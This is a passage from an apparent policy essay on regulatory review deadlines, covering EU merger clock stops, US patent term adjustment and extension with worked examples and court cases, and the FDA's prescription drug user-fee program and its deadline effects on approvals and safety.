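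The reason for the pause also has to be specific. The test in Omya, whether the missing or wrong information could significantly affect the decision, is sensible, but the Commission applies it and the judges mostly defer. Once a reviewer has accepted a file as complete, it could have a limited period, say two weeks, to find errors in it. After that, it could still ask for corrections, but the clock would keep running. This limit wouldn't protect a company that had lied. The Commission can already revoke a phase one clearance that rests on incorrect information, though Chambers reports only one such revocation, in 1999.

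It is harder to settle how long a pause may last. The court in Omya saw no need for a maximum, because the company decides when to answer. As of 2009, Ormosi found limits on these pauses in several countries, including Denmark, Hungary and Lithuania. Portugal had a limit for in-depth reviews, but its authority could still pause a first-phase case indefinitely. A cap is risky where a missed deadline means approval, because a company could withhold its answer until the pause ended and gain approval when the deadline passed. It would be safer to let the reviewer refuse the application once the pause reaches its maximum. A cap does not carry this risk where the reviewer must actively approve the application, as with medicines.

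The Hyundai case raises another problem with the length of a stoppage, because the reviewer went on investigating while the clock was stopped. Forbidding this would be wasteful, but days the reviewer spends on matters unrelated to the missing answer should not count as the applicant's delay, and should be recorded separately. The 2023 rules go a little way toward this by requiring the Commission to review the data it has received within a reasonable time, in case the missing item is no longer necessary.

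The Commission discloses that it has stopped the clock, but does not always say why. When it paused the Hyundai review for the third time, its website gave no reason, according to TradeWinds. A few days later, a spokesperson explained that it does this when companies are late with important information, as Competition Policy International's *EU to restart Hyundai Daewoo probe once data is provided* reported. The final documents, which came a year and a half after the third pause began, gave the exact dates and the request behind each pause. The EMA's public reports on approved medicines likewise list the dates of questions and answers only after the review is over. If regulators published the start date, the kind of information missing and the due date on the day of the pause, customers, competitors and shareholders could see who was causing the delay, and few business secrets would be revealed.

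## Patents: extra time as compensation for delay

A company whose merger review by the European Commission runs late gets no compensation, even if the Commission caused the delay. US patent law compensates applicants for delay by extending their patents. Each day the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) is late adds a day to the patent's term, and each day the applicant wastes removes one of those added days.

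A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention. The right ends 20 years after the owner applied for it but begins only when the office grants the patent, so a slow examination shortens it. Until Congress changed the law in 1994, a patent lasted 17 years from the grant, however long the examination took. Some applicants deliberately delayed their cases and obtained the patent once an industry had come to depend on the invention. Counting from the filing date removed the incentive to delay, but it also meant that honest applicants lost patent time when the office was slow. Congress responded in 1999 with patent term adjustment.

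### The deadlines

Section 154(b) of U.S. patent law (*Contents and term of patent; provisional rights*) gives the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) 14 months from filing to send its first substantive response. The office then has four months to answer each reply or appeal, to act after an appeal decision that leaves at least one claim allowable, and to issue the patent once the applicant has paid the final fee. The whole process should take no more than three years. USPTO's *Patent Term Adjustment Data* calls these the "14-4-4-4-36 timeframes". The patent lasts one day longer for each day the office runs over, and the statute sets no limit on the total.

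When a patent office misses a deadline, the applicant never gets a patent automatically. Automatic approval would be a strange rule here, since it would give the applicant an unexamined monopoly at the expense of everyone else in the market.

The main exclusion from the three years is continued examination, which an applicant requests in order to keep arguing after a final rejection. Appeals and secrecy orders fall under a separate rule. An applicant gets an extra day for each day of a secrecy order, which the government uses to keep an invention from being published for national security reasons. An appeal adds days only if the applicant wins, and a lost appeal doesn't count toward the three years either, so the side that was wrong about the invention bears the delay. That seems fair when neither side wasted the time.

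If two kinds of lateness fall on the same day, the office counts that day once. It then subtracts any period in which the applicant failed to make reasonable efforts to finish, including any time beyond three months taken to answer a letter. An applicant that couldn't answer within three months despite all due care can get back up to three of the extra months for each reply.

### A patent that is 671 days late

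Suppose a company files an application on January 1, 2020. The patent office's first response is due on March 1, 2021, but arrives on September 1. USPTO's *Period of Adjustment* (2024) counts the day after the due date as day one, so the response is 184 days late. The three years run out on January 1, 2023, and the patent issues 547 days later, on July 1, 2024. During the review, the company answers one letter 60 days late.

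The delay in responding ended in 2021, before the three-year limit had passed, so no day counts twice. The adjustment is 184 + 547 − 60 = 671 days. The patent would have expired on January 1, 2040 and now expires on November 2, 2041. The company can enforce it for about 17 years and four months instead of 15 and a half.

If the office had also been 30 days late in answering a reply in the summer of 2023, the total would still be 671 days, because the 547 days already include those 30. But if the company had requested continued examination on July 1, 2023, and the office had agreed to grant the patent on February 29, 2024, the 244 days in between would not count and the adjustment would fall to 427 days. *Patent Term Adjustment*, a chapter in a legal treatise, quotes an appeals court ruling that this exclusion applies even when the request comes after the three years are up.

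An examiner in a hurry can stop the count with a flawed letter, as long as it tells the applicant enough to respond. In *Pfizer v. Lee* (2016), an examiner told the applicant by letter to choose among several inventions in its application, then withdrew the letter and sent a corrected one. The court held that the withdrawn letter had met the 14-month deadline, and it reached the same result in *Idorsia v. Iancu* (2020). Purely clerical notices, such as one listing missing pages, don't stop the count.

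### Wyeth and the days that overlap

Before 2010 the office would have given the company in the example only 487 days. It reasoned that a late first response pushes back everything that follows, so a late response in the second year and a late patent in the fifth are partly the same delay. It therefore treated the two periods as overlapping, used the longer one, and subtracted the applicant's delay from it.

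Wyeth and Elan, which owned two patents on treatments for Alzheimer's disease, sued, and the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, sided with them. In *Wyeth v. Kappos* (2010), Judge Randall Rader wrote that a patent can't be late under the three-year guarantee until three years have passed. Two delays overlap only if they happen on the same calendar days.

| Patent | Days of missed deadlines | Days past three years | Days in both | Applicant delay | Office's old total | Court's total |
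|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 184 | 547 | 0 | 60 | 487 | 671 |
| Wyeth's first patent | 610 | 345 | 51 | 148 | 462 | 756 |
| Wyeth's second patent | 336 | 827 | 106 | 335 | 492 | 722 |

The court admitted that its reading could produce odd results. If two patents each issued 30 days after the three-year mark, but the office had missed an early deadline by 30 days on only one of them, that patent's owner would get 60 extra days and the other would get 30, though both had waited equally long. The office's method had odd results too. An applicant whose patent was 400 days behind on early deadlines and then a further year late at the end would get 400 days, the same as an applicant who had only the early delay.

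The ruling is hard to fault as a reading of the statute, but the office's approach had some merit as a measure of what applicants lose. The House report on the 1999 law promised diligent applicants at least 17 years, and the three-year guarantee achieves that by itself. Adding the early delays gives some owners more time than they lost. However, the same report predicted that most patents would last considerably longer than 17 years, and the statute contains no 17-year ceiling.

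The extra days mattered enough that Hospira, a maker of generic drugs, and the trade association of the brand-name drug companies both filed briefs in the case. Luckow and Balsarotti's *Statistical Analysis of Federal District Court Cases Seeking Longer Patent Term Adjustments* examined more than 175 lawsuits filed between September 2008, when the trial judge ruled for Wyeth, and July 2010.

### Supernus and the days nobody could have used

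The other big dispute was about what counts as the applicant's fault. Supernus Pharmaceuticals applied in April 2006 for a patent on a slow-release pill. After a final rejection, it asked for continued examination on February 22, 2011. Meanwhile it had obtained a related patent in Europe, and on August 21, 2012 the European Patent Office notified it that the drug maker Sandoz was opposing that patent. Applicants have to tell the US patent office about such oppositions, and Supernus took 100 days to do so.

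The patent office counted 646 days of delay against Supernus, starting from the request in February 2011. Under the office's rules, an applicant that sends extra documents after a reply is late from the date of the reply. There is an exception for documents sent within 30 days of the applicant learning about them, and Supernus had missed that deadline. But for the first 546 of the 646 days, Supernus had not yet received the opposition notice it was supposed to pass on.

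According to Justia's *Supernus Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Iancu* (2019), the patent office found 1,656 days of missed deadlines and 665 days past the three-year limit. It subtracted 175 days for overlap and 886 for applicant delay, leaving 1,260. The Federal Circuit reversed. Zuhn (2019) recounts that the court relied on the statute, which requires the deduction to be "equal to" the time in which the applicant failed to make reasonable efforts. The office may decide what counts as reasonable, but it can't deduct days on which the applicant had nothing to do. Removing those 546 days from the deduction would bring the adjustment to 1,806 days, almost five years.

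The office had relied on an earlier case, *Gilead v. Lee*, in which the applicant sent extra documents 57 days after a reply. The court had let those days count against Gilead even without proof that they slowed the examiner down. But Gilead could have sent the documents with its reply, while the office didn't dispute that Supernus had no way to move its application forward during the 546 days, according to IPWatchdog's *Federal Circuit Again Considers USPTO Calculation of PTA* (2019).

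Together, the cases give a workable test, under which a reviewer can count idle days against a party without showing that the days caused harm, but only if the party could have acted on those days. The European Commission had more freedom than this test allows when it retroactively canceled nine weeks of Omya's review.

None of these disputes delays a patent. The office announces its count of extra days by the day the patent issues. The owner can ask once for reconsideration and then has 180 days to sue in a federal court in Virginia. Competitors can't challenge the count before the grant, but if the owner later sues one of them for infringement during the added time, that competitor can argue that the extra days were invalid (35 U.S.C. 282(c)).

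### Drugs: half the testing time

A drug's patent usually keeps running while the company waits for the FDA to approve the drug for sale. The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, which also gave the FDA 180 days to decide on generic drugs, dealt with this problem as part of a trade. USPTO guidance describes two distortions that Congress wanted to remove. Brand-name companies lost the early years of their patents waiting for approval. Generic companies couldn't begin the testing they needed until the patent expired, so the owner kept its monopoly for a while afterward. The act gave brand-name companies longer patents and, in return, let generic companies, which would bear much of the cost of the extra time, test early.

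The U.S. Code's *Extension of patent term* (section 156) sets the rules for this extension. It counts only days after the patent is issued. The testing phase runs from the start of permitted human trials until the company applies for approval, and the approval phase runs from then until the FDA grants it. The FDA first subtracts any days on which the company failed to act with due diligence. The extension is half of the remaining testing time plus all of the remaining approval time. It can't exceed five years or leave the patent with more than 14 years to run after approval.

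Suppose a patent issues on January 1, 2013 and is due to expire on January 1, 2030. Human trials start on January 1, 2014. The company applies for approval six years later, and the FDA approves the drug on January 1, 2021. The extension is half of the six years of testing plus the full year of review, or four years. The patent had nine years left at approval, so the extension brings the remaining term to 13 years, within the 14-year cap. The patent now expires on January 1, 2034, which restores four of the seven years the company spent in testing and review.

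If the company had been idle for a year, it would lose six months of the extension if that year fell during the trials, or a full year if it fell during the approval phase. If the trials had taken nine years instead of six, the formula would give five and a half years, and the cap would cut that to five, leaving the company with 11 years of protected sales.

An adjustment can reduce the extension a patent receives. Suppose the same patent had already received a two-year adjustment because the patent office was slow. Without an extension, it would expire in 2032, 11 years after approval, so the 14-year cap would allow an extension of only three years. The patent would end in 2035 instead of 2034, so the two-year adjustment would add only one year.

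The extension is also narrower than an adjustment. During the added time, a patent on a drug protects only the drug's approved uses. The company can extend only one patent per review and normally must apply within 60 days of approval. If a patent is about to expire while the FDA is still deciding, the company can get interim extensions of up to a year each.

The patent office adds days to a patent only when it misses a deadline, but a drug company gets back the whole approval phase, up to the caps, even if the FDA is on time. In effect, the law compensates drug companies for having to go through a review at all. It restores all of the approval time, which is largely outside their control, but only half of the testing time, which they largely control.

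The two laws also have different procedures for identifying an applicant's delay. The patent office can calculate it from the dates on the letters in its own file. The FDA has to examine a drug company's diligence only if someone petitions within 180 days of the published calculation and gives grounds for doubting that diligence. The law defines diligence as the "attention, continuous directed effort, and timeliness" that people ordinarily show during such a review. A generic manufacturer has good reason to petition, but it would have to find out how a rival ran its trials, and much of that information is private.

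### How large the adjustments are

Most patents have received some extra time in recent years. The law firm Sterne Kessler (2022) cites USPTO figures showing that more than half of the patents granted in December 2019 did, with an average adjustment of about 142 days.

The figures were much larger a decade earlier. Dennis Crouch, a law professor, studied 1,860 patents issued between April and July 2010 in *Unreasonable Patent Applicant Delay and the USPTO Backlog* (2010), published on his blog, Patently-O. The average application took 46.1 months. The patent office was responsible for 17.5 months of excess delay per patent, and applicants for 1.9 months.

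Delays are probably growing again. Crouch (2026), in *Bipartisan Skepticism Greets Director Squires at First House Oversight Hearing*, reports that only 10% of first responses now arrive within the 14 months. In *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* (November 2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, put the number of applications awaiting a first decision at 838,000 in January 2025 and about 756,000 in August 2026. The patent office wants to get below 599,000, but GAO doubts that it can before 2031 unless fewer examiners quit. The share of examiners leaving each year rose from 2.9% in 2020 to 7.6% in 2025.

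While that backlog shrank, the average wait for a final decision grew by 11%, perhaps partly because examiners who clear first responses have less time for other work. According to Law360's *USPTO Is Seeing A Rise In Continued Examination Requests*, those requests have risen sharply, partly because the office has worked through so many new applications. Time in continued examination adds no days to a patent's term under the three-year guarantee, so applicants bear most of that delay themselves. They get days back only if the office also misses a four-month deadline.

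### Do applicants slow down on purpose?

Crouch's 2010 study suggests that most applicants cause little delay that counts against them. In his sample, 43% had no applicant delay and the median delay was 11 days. Many of the longest delays came from owners reviving abandoned applications or sending in documents late. If companies were stalling to gain time, they were mostly doing it within the rules.

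An applicant can take three months to answer each letter from the patent office without losing any extra time. Once the office has missed its three-year deadline for issuing the patent, those months also lengthen the patent. If the company in the first example had sent two such replies in 2023, about 180 of its 547 extra days would have come from its own time spent replying. Crouch's figures don't show how often this happens, because he counted only the delay that the office deducts.

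Most applicants gain little from waiting. Each day of delay moves a day of protection from the start of the patent to the end, when most inventions are worth less. Drugs are often an exception. A drug may still be in trials while the office examines the patent application, so its maker gives up little by waiting, and the extra days come when the drug is on sale.

### Who pays for the extra time

Competitors and customers pay for the added time years after the delay, and most of them had no part in it.

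Extra patent time on a big drug can be expensive for its buyers. Suppose a medicine brings in $1 billion a year and its buyers would spend 80% less once generics arrive. Each added day then costs them about $2.2 million, and the 671 days in the first example would cost almost $1.5 billion. Much of that money goes from patients and insurers to the company, which may spend some of it on research. Some of it is lost outright, because some patients will go without the drug.

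The extra time also fairly often fails to compensate the owners who were delayed. Owners must pay fees to keep a patent in force, and the last fee, $8,280 for large companies, is due 11 and a half years after the grant. According to Crouch, roughly 60% of owners now let their patents lapse before the end of the term. Extra time at the end is worth nothing to them, however long the office kept them waiting. Owners who keep their patents still have to wait for the compensation, and at an interest rate of 7%, a dollar of profit 20 years from now is worth about 26 cents today.

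The loss from delay comes much sooner than the extra time meant to compensate for it. The USPTO (2026) estimated in an April press release that cutting the wait by one week raises an American company's value by about $35,000 on average. The agency has an interest in a high number, but it is plausible that shorter waits raise a company's value, since a young company may need a patent to raise money or license its invention.

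A patent owner can claim a reasonable royalty from anyone who used the invention between the application's publication and the patent's grant, if the user knew about the published application and the final patent is substantially identical to it. This royalty matches the loss better than extra years of protection do, because a firm that benefited during the delay pays it, whereas future customers pay for the extra years. Many applicants won't qualify, though, because they often have to narrow their claims to get a patent.

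The case for compensating applicants with extra time is still reasonable. It costs the treasury nothing and, unlike approval by default, lets the examiner finish the review. It also quantifies each side's delay. A legislature that wanted to pay applicants in cash would need an appropriation and would probably end up arguing about what each invention was worth. With extra time, the market determines the value, so extending a worthless patent gives its owner nothing.

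Adding time to patents does little to make the patent office faster. More than 25 years after Congress promised a first response within 14 months, the office misses that deadline nine times out of ten. Part of the reason is surely hiring and the large number of applications, which no penalty would have fixed. But the office loses no money when it is late, and the customers who will eventually pay for the delay don't yet know they have a reason to complain.

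## Drug user fees: paying for enough reviewers

In 1984 Congress gave drug companies extra patent time to make up for time spent waiting for FDA review. In 1992 it tried to shorten the wait by having the companies pay for more reviewers.

Since 1962 the FDA had needed to approve each new drug explicitly, under a 180-day deadline that carried no penalty, and by 1991 a review took 33 months on average. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA), companies pay fees that the FDA spends on reviewing drugs, and in return the agency accepts goals for how quickly it will answer. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) describes the law's intended winners as drug companies and people with serious diseases, especially those who had organized politically.

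If the FDA misses a goal, the drug stays off the market until the agency acts. The goals aren't in the statute. Officials negotiate them with the industry before each renewal of the law and record them in a letter, and no law requires the FDA to meet them, as KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* notes.

Much of the pressure to meet the goals comes from the law's expiry date. Congress wrote the act to last five years and has renewed it six times, most recently in 2022. If the FDA kept missing the goals, it would still have to ask Congress and the companies for the money again. Carpenter and colleagues point out that missing the goals could cost the FDA tens of millions of dollars in payroll funding and bring embarrassment and pressure from Congress.

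The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. The FDA's drug center grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, though some of that growth came before the fees. We can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement came from the fees, since the goals, the new staff and pressure from patients all arrived at about the same time. The goal for most drugs was 10 or 12 months, but reviews still averaged 19 because of what the FDA counts as an answer.

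### On time after 27 months

The letter now in force is FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*. The most important applications it covers are those for new molecular entities, drugs with an active ingredient the FDA has not approved before. For these, the agency promises to act on 90% of standard applications within 10 months and 90% of priority applications within six. A drug gets priority if it would significantly improve on existing treatments or if no satisfactory treatment exists. Both periods start 60 days after the application arrives, so the targets are about 12 and eight months from submission.

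The FDA uses the first 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review, and can refuse to file it if it isn't. To avoid a refusal, companies usually meet the reviewers beforehand and agree on what the application must contain. They may send a few minor pieces up to 30 days late, but not major ones such as the report of a main clinical trial. A company can insist on a review after a refusal, but the reviewers generally won't read anything it sends later or ask it any questions. If they turn the drug down, they will look at the next version "as available resources permit".

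If the company sends in something large during the review, such as a new safety study, the FDA can extend the goal date by three months, once in each round of review. The letter says it should normally do so only if the new material could lead to approval in that round. The FDA can also extend the date by three months if the company left a factory off its list and the FDA decides it needs to inspect that factory. These extensions have a fixed length, so they can't turn into a 16-month pause like the one in the Brussels review of Hyundai's merger.

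The promise is to "review and act on" an application, which means completing the review and sending a decision letter. The letter either approves the drug or, as a complete response letter, turns it down for now and must list each deficiency in detail. The company can fix the problems and resubmit, which starts a new review goal of two months for small corrections or six months for substantial ones.

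Suppose a standard application arrives on January 1, 2026. The FDA accepts it, the 10 months start on March 2, and the goal date is January 2, 2027. In fall 2026 the company sends a major new study, and the FDA moves the goal date to April 2, 2027. That day it sends a complete response letter. The company takes six months to deal with the problems and resubmits on October 2. Six months later, on April 2, 2028, the FDA approves the drug. The review took 27 months. The FDA had the file for 21 of them and met every goal.

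So the goals measure how fast the FDA sends letters, which is related to how soon patients get drugs but not the same. A reviewer running out of time can stay on schedule by sending a complete response letter, much as FDA reviewers in the 1950s used letters of incompleteness to hold off automatic approval. The duty to list every fault makes this harder to do without a real reason. Since the goal is 90%, the FDA can be late on one application in ten and still meet it, and the companies whose reviews are late get no compensation.

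### Where the money comes from

A drug application that needs clinical data costs $4,600,753 in the fiscal year that began in October 2026, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. An application that doesn't need clinical data costs half as much. Companies also pay $416,857 a year for each prescription product already approved, up to five products per application. Drugs for rare diseases are exempt from the application fee, and a small company can get it waived for its first drug. If the FDA refuses to file an application, it refunds 75% of the fee. It gives no refund when a review runs late, though some other licensing laws provide for one.

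FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* explains that the agency sets its rates so that 80% of the revenue comes from annual charges on approved products and 20% from application fees. Companies with drugs on sale therefore pay for most of the work on drugs not yet on sale. This keeps the budget steadier, because the number of applications varies from year to year. All the money goes into one pool, and no company is buying a review of its own product.

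In the 2025 fiscal year, the FDA spent $1.36 billion in fees and $399 million in public money on reviewing drugs, so fees covered about 77% of the total. In 2008, fees covered about half of the $680 million total, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

That share has grown despite a rule meant to protect public funding. Fees are supposed to add to taxpayer funding, and BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade association, stresses that they "do not substitute for Congressional appropriations". The statute bars the FDA from collecting or spending the fees unless it spends at least as much public money on drug review each year as it did in 1997, adjusted for inflation, and Congress keeps the agency's overall budget for salaries and expenses above a similar minimum.

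This rule strongly discourages cuts below the floor, since even a small one could cost the FDA more than a billion dollars in fees. But the floor rises only with inflation. In 2025 it was about $288 million, so Congress could have cut its actual contribution by more than a quarter without breaking the rule. When the work grows faster than prices, taxpayers don't have to cover the difference, and companies have covered most of it. BIO is right that the fees add to total funding, but over time they have also come to make up most of it.

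The fees and public money together paid for 5,153 full-time positions in 2025. The current agreement funds 352 new posts over five years, up from 230 in the previous one, according to Pink Sheet's *PDUFA VII's Big Commitments*, and most of them are for the center that reviews vaccines, gene therapies and other biological products. But funding a post doesn't guarantee that it will be filled. In 2025 the fee formula included a small extra sum for a growing workload. The drug center used it to create four reviewer posts and had filled one by the end of the year, while the biologics center had added none. Meanwhile the FDA's unspent fees rose from $297 million to $414 million.

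### Approvals that bunch up at the deadline

The review goals changed the timing of FDA approvals. Carpenter and colleagues studied 1,034 drugs approved from 1950 to 2008 and estimated the chance that a drug still under review would be approved in each month. For priority drugs under the six-month goal, that chance was about eight times higher in the sixth month than in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had dropped almost twelvefold. Before the fee law, there was no peak at six months. For standard drugs, the peak came at 12 months when that was the goal, and moved to 10 when the goal did. It is hard to explain that shift by anything except the goal.

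The drop after the deadline matters to any company whose drug just misses it. A late decision can no longer help the agency meet its target of deciding 90% of applications on time, so reviewers have less reason to hurry with it than with a drug whose deadline is still ahead.

Whether this rush made drugs less safe is much more controversial. In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn. They compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. They found that 14% of the near-deadline drugs later received a black-box warning, the FDA's strongest label warning, or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 3% of the others.

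The FDA said it couldn't reproduce the numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, the deputy director of its drug center, also objected that the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. If so, the study had put many drugs in the wrong group.

That July Carpenter published a correction. He admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings, but said the FDA's records had "missed a whole bunch" of them. He also released his data and a 151-page memo. In the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near their deadlines had severe problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others. The gap had shrunk from nearly fivefold to threefold.

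That is about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. A difference this large is unlikely to be pure chance, but a few corrections could change it. If four of the 13 belonged in the other group, the rates would be roughly 10% and 7%, and the difference would probably have drawn little attention.

The 2012 paper was a second attempt with more drugs and more statistical controls, including the disease each drug treats, the company's experience and whether the drug had priority. It covered 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007. The odds of a later black-box warning were 3.3 times higher for the near-deadline drugs, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times higher. Because withdrawals are so rare, the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5 to 32. The near-deadline drugs also had more safety alerts, but they weren't clearly more likely to have a dosage form taken off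 the market.

FDA economists disagreed again. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argue that the 2012 data contain several clear errors and that the analysis omits obvious confounding factors. When they corrected the data and added those factors, the link was no longer statistically significant. Nardinelli had also written the FDA's reply to the 2008 study. The agency has a stake in the answer, as did Carpenter, who had a published result to defend.

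A link like this could appear without any rushing, for two reasons. Easy drugs may be approved early while drugs with worrying data take all the time available, in which case the deadline group would do worse under any schedule. The 2012 paper also counted months from when the company first submitted the drug. A drug that got a complete response letter, came back with more data and won approval in month 20 would count as approved away from the deadline, even though its reviewers had a second deadline to meet. Such drugs have had two rounds of review, which might make the comparison group look unusually safe. Counting this way would also help explain why the FDA thought most approvals came at the deadline when Carpenter put only 28% there.

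However, rushing could plausibly do harm, because reviewers write the label, which contains the warnings, last. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried about having too little time at the end of reviews, when they consult outside advisers and settle the label's wording. Carpenter and colleagues also found that drugs reviewed under the goals were less likely to go before an advisory committee than earlier drugs had been. One would expect hurried labels to miss some warnings, so that a black-box warning might appear two years after approval.

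The bunching of approvals just before the goal date is well established, and the safety effect is plausible but unproven. If the safety effect is real, it comes mostly from making everything depend on one date. A reviewer with a good drug and an unfinished label has to choose between signing now, sending a complete response letter that may delay the company by six months or more, and missing the goal date. The major-amendment extension applies only if the company has submitted a major amendment. Giving a reviewer two or three more weeks to finish a label, without counting the drug as late, would do patients little harm.

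### What the faster reviews were worth

The best-known estimate of the benefits comes from Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*. They used drug sales to estimate the value of earlier access and found that the fee law had benefited producers by $7 billion to $11 billion and consumers by $7 billion to $20 billion. The gains were equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life.

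They compared this gain with the harm from drugs that companies submitted under the first two versions of the law and later withdrew for safety reasons. They assumed that the law caused all of these withdrawals and that the drugs had never helped anybody. Even so, they estimated the loss at about 56,000 years of life. By these estimates, the law saved at least two and a half times as many years as were lost. In a related paper, Philipson and Sun put the gain from faster reviews at $18 billion to $31 billion and the safety cost at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion.

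The authors call 56,000 an extreme upper bound, and for the withdrawn drugs it probably is. But most drugs with serious safety problems stay on the market with a stronger warning, and the estimate leaves out any harm they did before the warning was added. The estimate of benefits is also weak, because it converts drug spending into life-years instead of counting patients who lived longer. Senator Nelson's objection to Peltzman's study, that doctors prescribe some drugs that do little good, could be raised here too. The calculation also depends on how much of the faster review is credited to the law.

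Only a large error in these estimates would turn the gain into a loss, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm overall. Their rough estimate of the harm associates each safety withdrawal with almost 30,000 additional reports of deaths. But those reports show only that somebody suspected a drug, and Carpenter and colleagues warn against reading them as deaths that the drugs caused. The two bodies of work mostly address different questions. Philipson's is about whether patients were better off with faster reviews than with the old ones, and they probably were. Carpenter's is about whether the FDA could have had most of the speed with fewer mistakes, which may well have been possible. The second question is more useful for anyone designing a new deadline.

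### Does the money buy the agency?

The FDA gets three-quarters of its review budget from the companies it regulates, which is bound to attract suspicion. The way the fees work makes the crudest charge, that the agency approves drugs to please these companies, unlikely. The FDA keeps the same fee whether it approves a drug or turns it down. Approval does bring in a new annual payment, but the statute fixes the total that the agency aims to collect, so another approved product mainly lowers the rate for everyone else.

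Carpenter's findings don't support the claim that fees alone corrupted reviewers either, though people often cite them for it. The drugs approved near the deadline and those approved far from it came through the same fee-funded agency. If fees alone were the cause, both groups should have had as many problems. The pressure seems to come from the deadline, which might have had the same effect if Congress had funded the reviews with ordinary tax money.

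The fees do give drug companies influence over what the FDA promises to do, because the companies negotiate the goals letter. In the 2026 talks, the FDA wanted a $10 million penalty for companies that tested a drug in humans for the first time overseas. This became a $2 million discount for companies that did this testing in the United States, according to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026). The companies secured the change within a few months, though the proposed penalty had little to do with reviewing drugs.

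Patients and consumers have a smaller role. The FDA held a series of consultation meetings with them, and at the sixth, in April 2026, it gave consumer groups an overview of an agreement it had already drafted. According to the minutes (FDA, 2026), the groups raised concerns about public health, transparency and independent researchers' access to data. After the negotiations closed, patient and consumer groups asked for short briefings on the technical parts and asked whether they would see the proposed changes to the statute. FDA staff said they would consider it.

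This influence shapes what the agency measures. The FDA has a goal for how many applications it answers in 10 months, which the companies watch closely, but none for how many labels turn out to need a serious new warning within two years. An FDA manager who is short of staff knows that the speed goal will come up at the next renewal and the warnings will not. Giving patient groups a seat in the negotiations and adding a safety measure to the letter would deal with more of the problem than replacing the fees with tax money, which Congress shows no sign of offering.

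### Fewer staff and faster promises

The fee system depends on the FDA being able to use the money to employ enough reviewers, and since 2025 that has been in doubt. That spring the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the FDA, cut about 3,500 of the agency's jobs. The department said it was sparing drug reviewers, but reviewers depend on other staff to arrange their meetings, handle their files and settle policy questions, and some reviewers left on their own.

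Eglovitch (2026) reports in *PDUFA VIII* that industry representatives at a February 2026 negotiating session asked why the payroll covered by fees had gone up in a year of staff cuts. The financial report shows that this payroll rose by about 6%, to $972 million, while spending on operations fell by a third. Higher pay per person probably explains a good part of the increase, since the formula allowed for more than 4% inflation that year. Still, the question is fair, because the companies expected their fees to pay for reviewers.

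Some FDA decisions came late. In June 2025 the agency told KalVista Pharmaceuticals that it would miss the June 17 goal date for a pill against attacks of hereditary swelling because of a heavy workload and limited resources. It approved the pill in early July, a few weeks late. Stealth BioTherapeutics had a much harder time with a drug for Barth syndrome, a rare genetic disease that weakens the heart. The FDA refused to file its application in 2021. The agency accepted a later application, extended the goal date by three months to April 29, 2025, missed that date, and in May sent a complete response letter declining to approve the drug. It approved the drug that September.

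Stealth's case shows how little the goal date guarantees. The data were thin, as they usually are for a disease with so few patients, and the FDA might have struggled with them even if fully staffed. But a few months without an answer can force a small company that depends on investors to lay people off, and the fee law doesn't compensate it for the delay. The two cases show that a company can pay fees for review capacity and still face delays when someone else cuts the staff, though they are too few to tell whether the FDA fell below 90% overall.

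While it was losing staff, the FDA also promised much faster reviews to selected companies. In June 2025 it announced national priority vouchers, created without new legislation, for companies whose products served aims such as moving drug manufacturing to the United States or meeting a public health crisis. A company with a voucher could expect a decision in one to two months instead of 10 to 12. The agency named the first nine recipients that October.

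Part of the speed came from reviewers starting work before the official count began. Companies had to send the manufacturing section and the draft label at least 60 days before the rest of the application. The European Commission similarly holds long talks before a merger filing, but the FDA said openly how long its early stage would be. Starting on the label early is also a sensible way to address the worry about rushed labels.

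The way the vouchers divide reviewers' time is harder to defend. Every company with a drug on sale or an application in line helps pay for the same staff. If the reviewers drop other work to finish a voucher drug in six weeks, the companies waiting on that work bear the delay and can't see that this has happened. When Barr Laboratories asked a court to move its generic drugs forward in 1991, the judges refused because it would have been unfair to the other companies in line. With the vouchers, the agency itself moves some drugs forward, and it chooses them by criteria loose enough to invite lobbying.

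### Renewing the law before September 2027

The FDA's authority to collect the fees ends on September 30, 2027. Talks on the next version, for fiscal years 2028 to 2032, began with a public meeting in July 2025. Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said he wanted lower fees to help small companies and academic inventors, but only after ensuring "a program that works very well" (Eglovitch, 2025, *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees as reauthorization process begins*). The technical negotiations ended by mid-May 2026 (American Action Forum, 2026, *PDUFA VIII*). The FDA published the draft letter on August 14, held a public meeting in September and took comments until October 16. Congress still has to pass a law to renew the fees.

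The draft keeps the basic bargain and adds a new way to extend the goal date, which Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) describes. The FDA often inspects the plant where a company will make its drug, and if it finds serious faults late in the review, it usually has to send a complete response letter. Under the draft, the FDA would warn the company that the faults might lead to such a letter. The company could then ask for a meeting to show what it has fixed, and the FDA could extend the goal date once, by three months.

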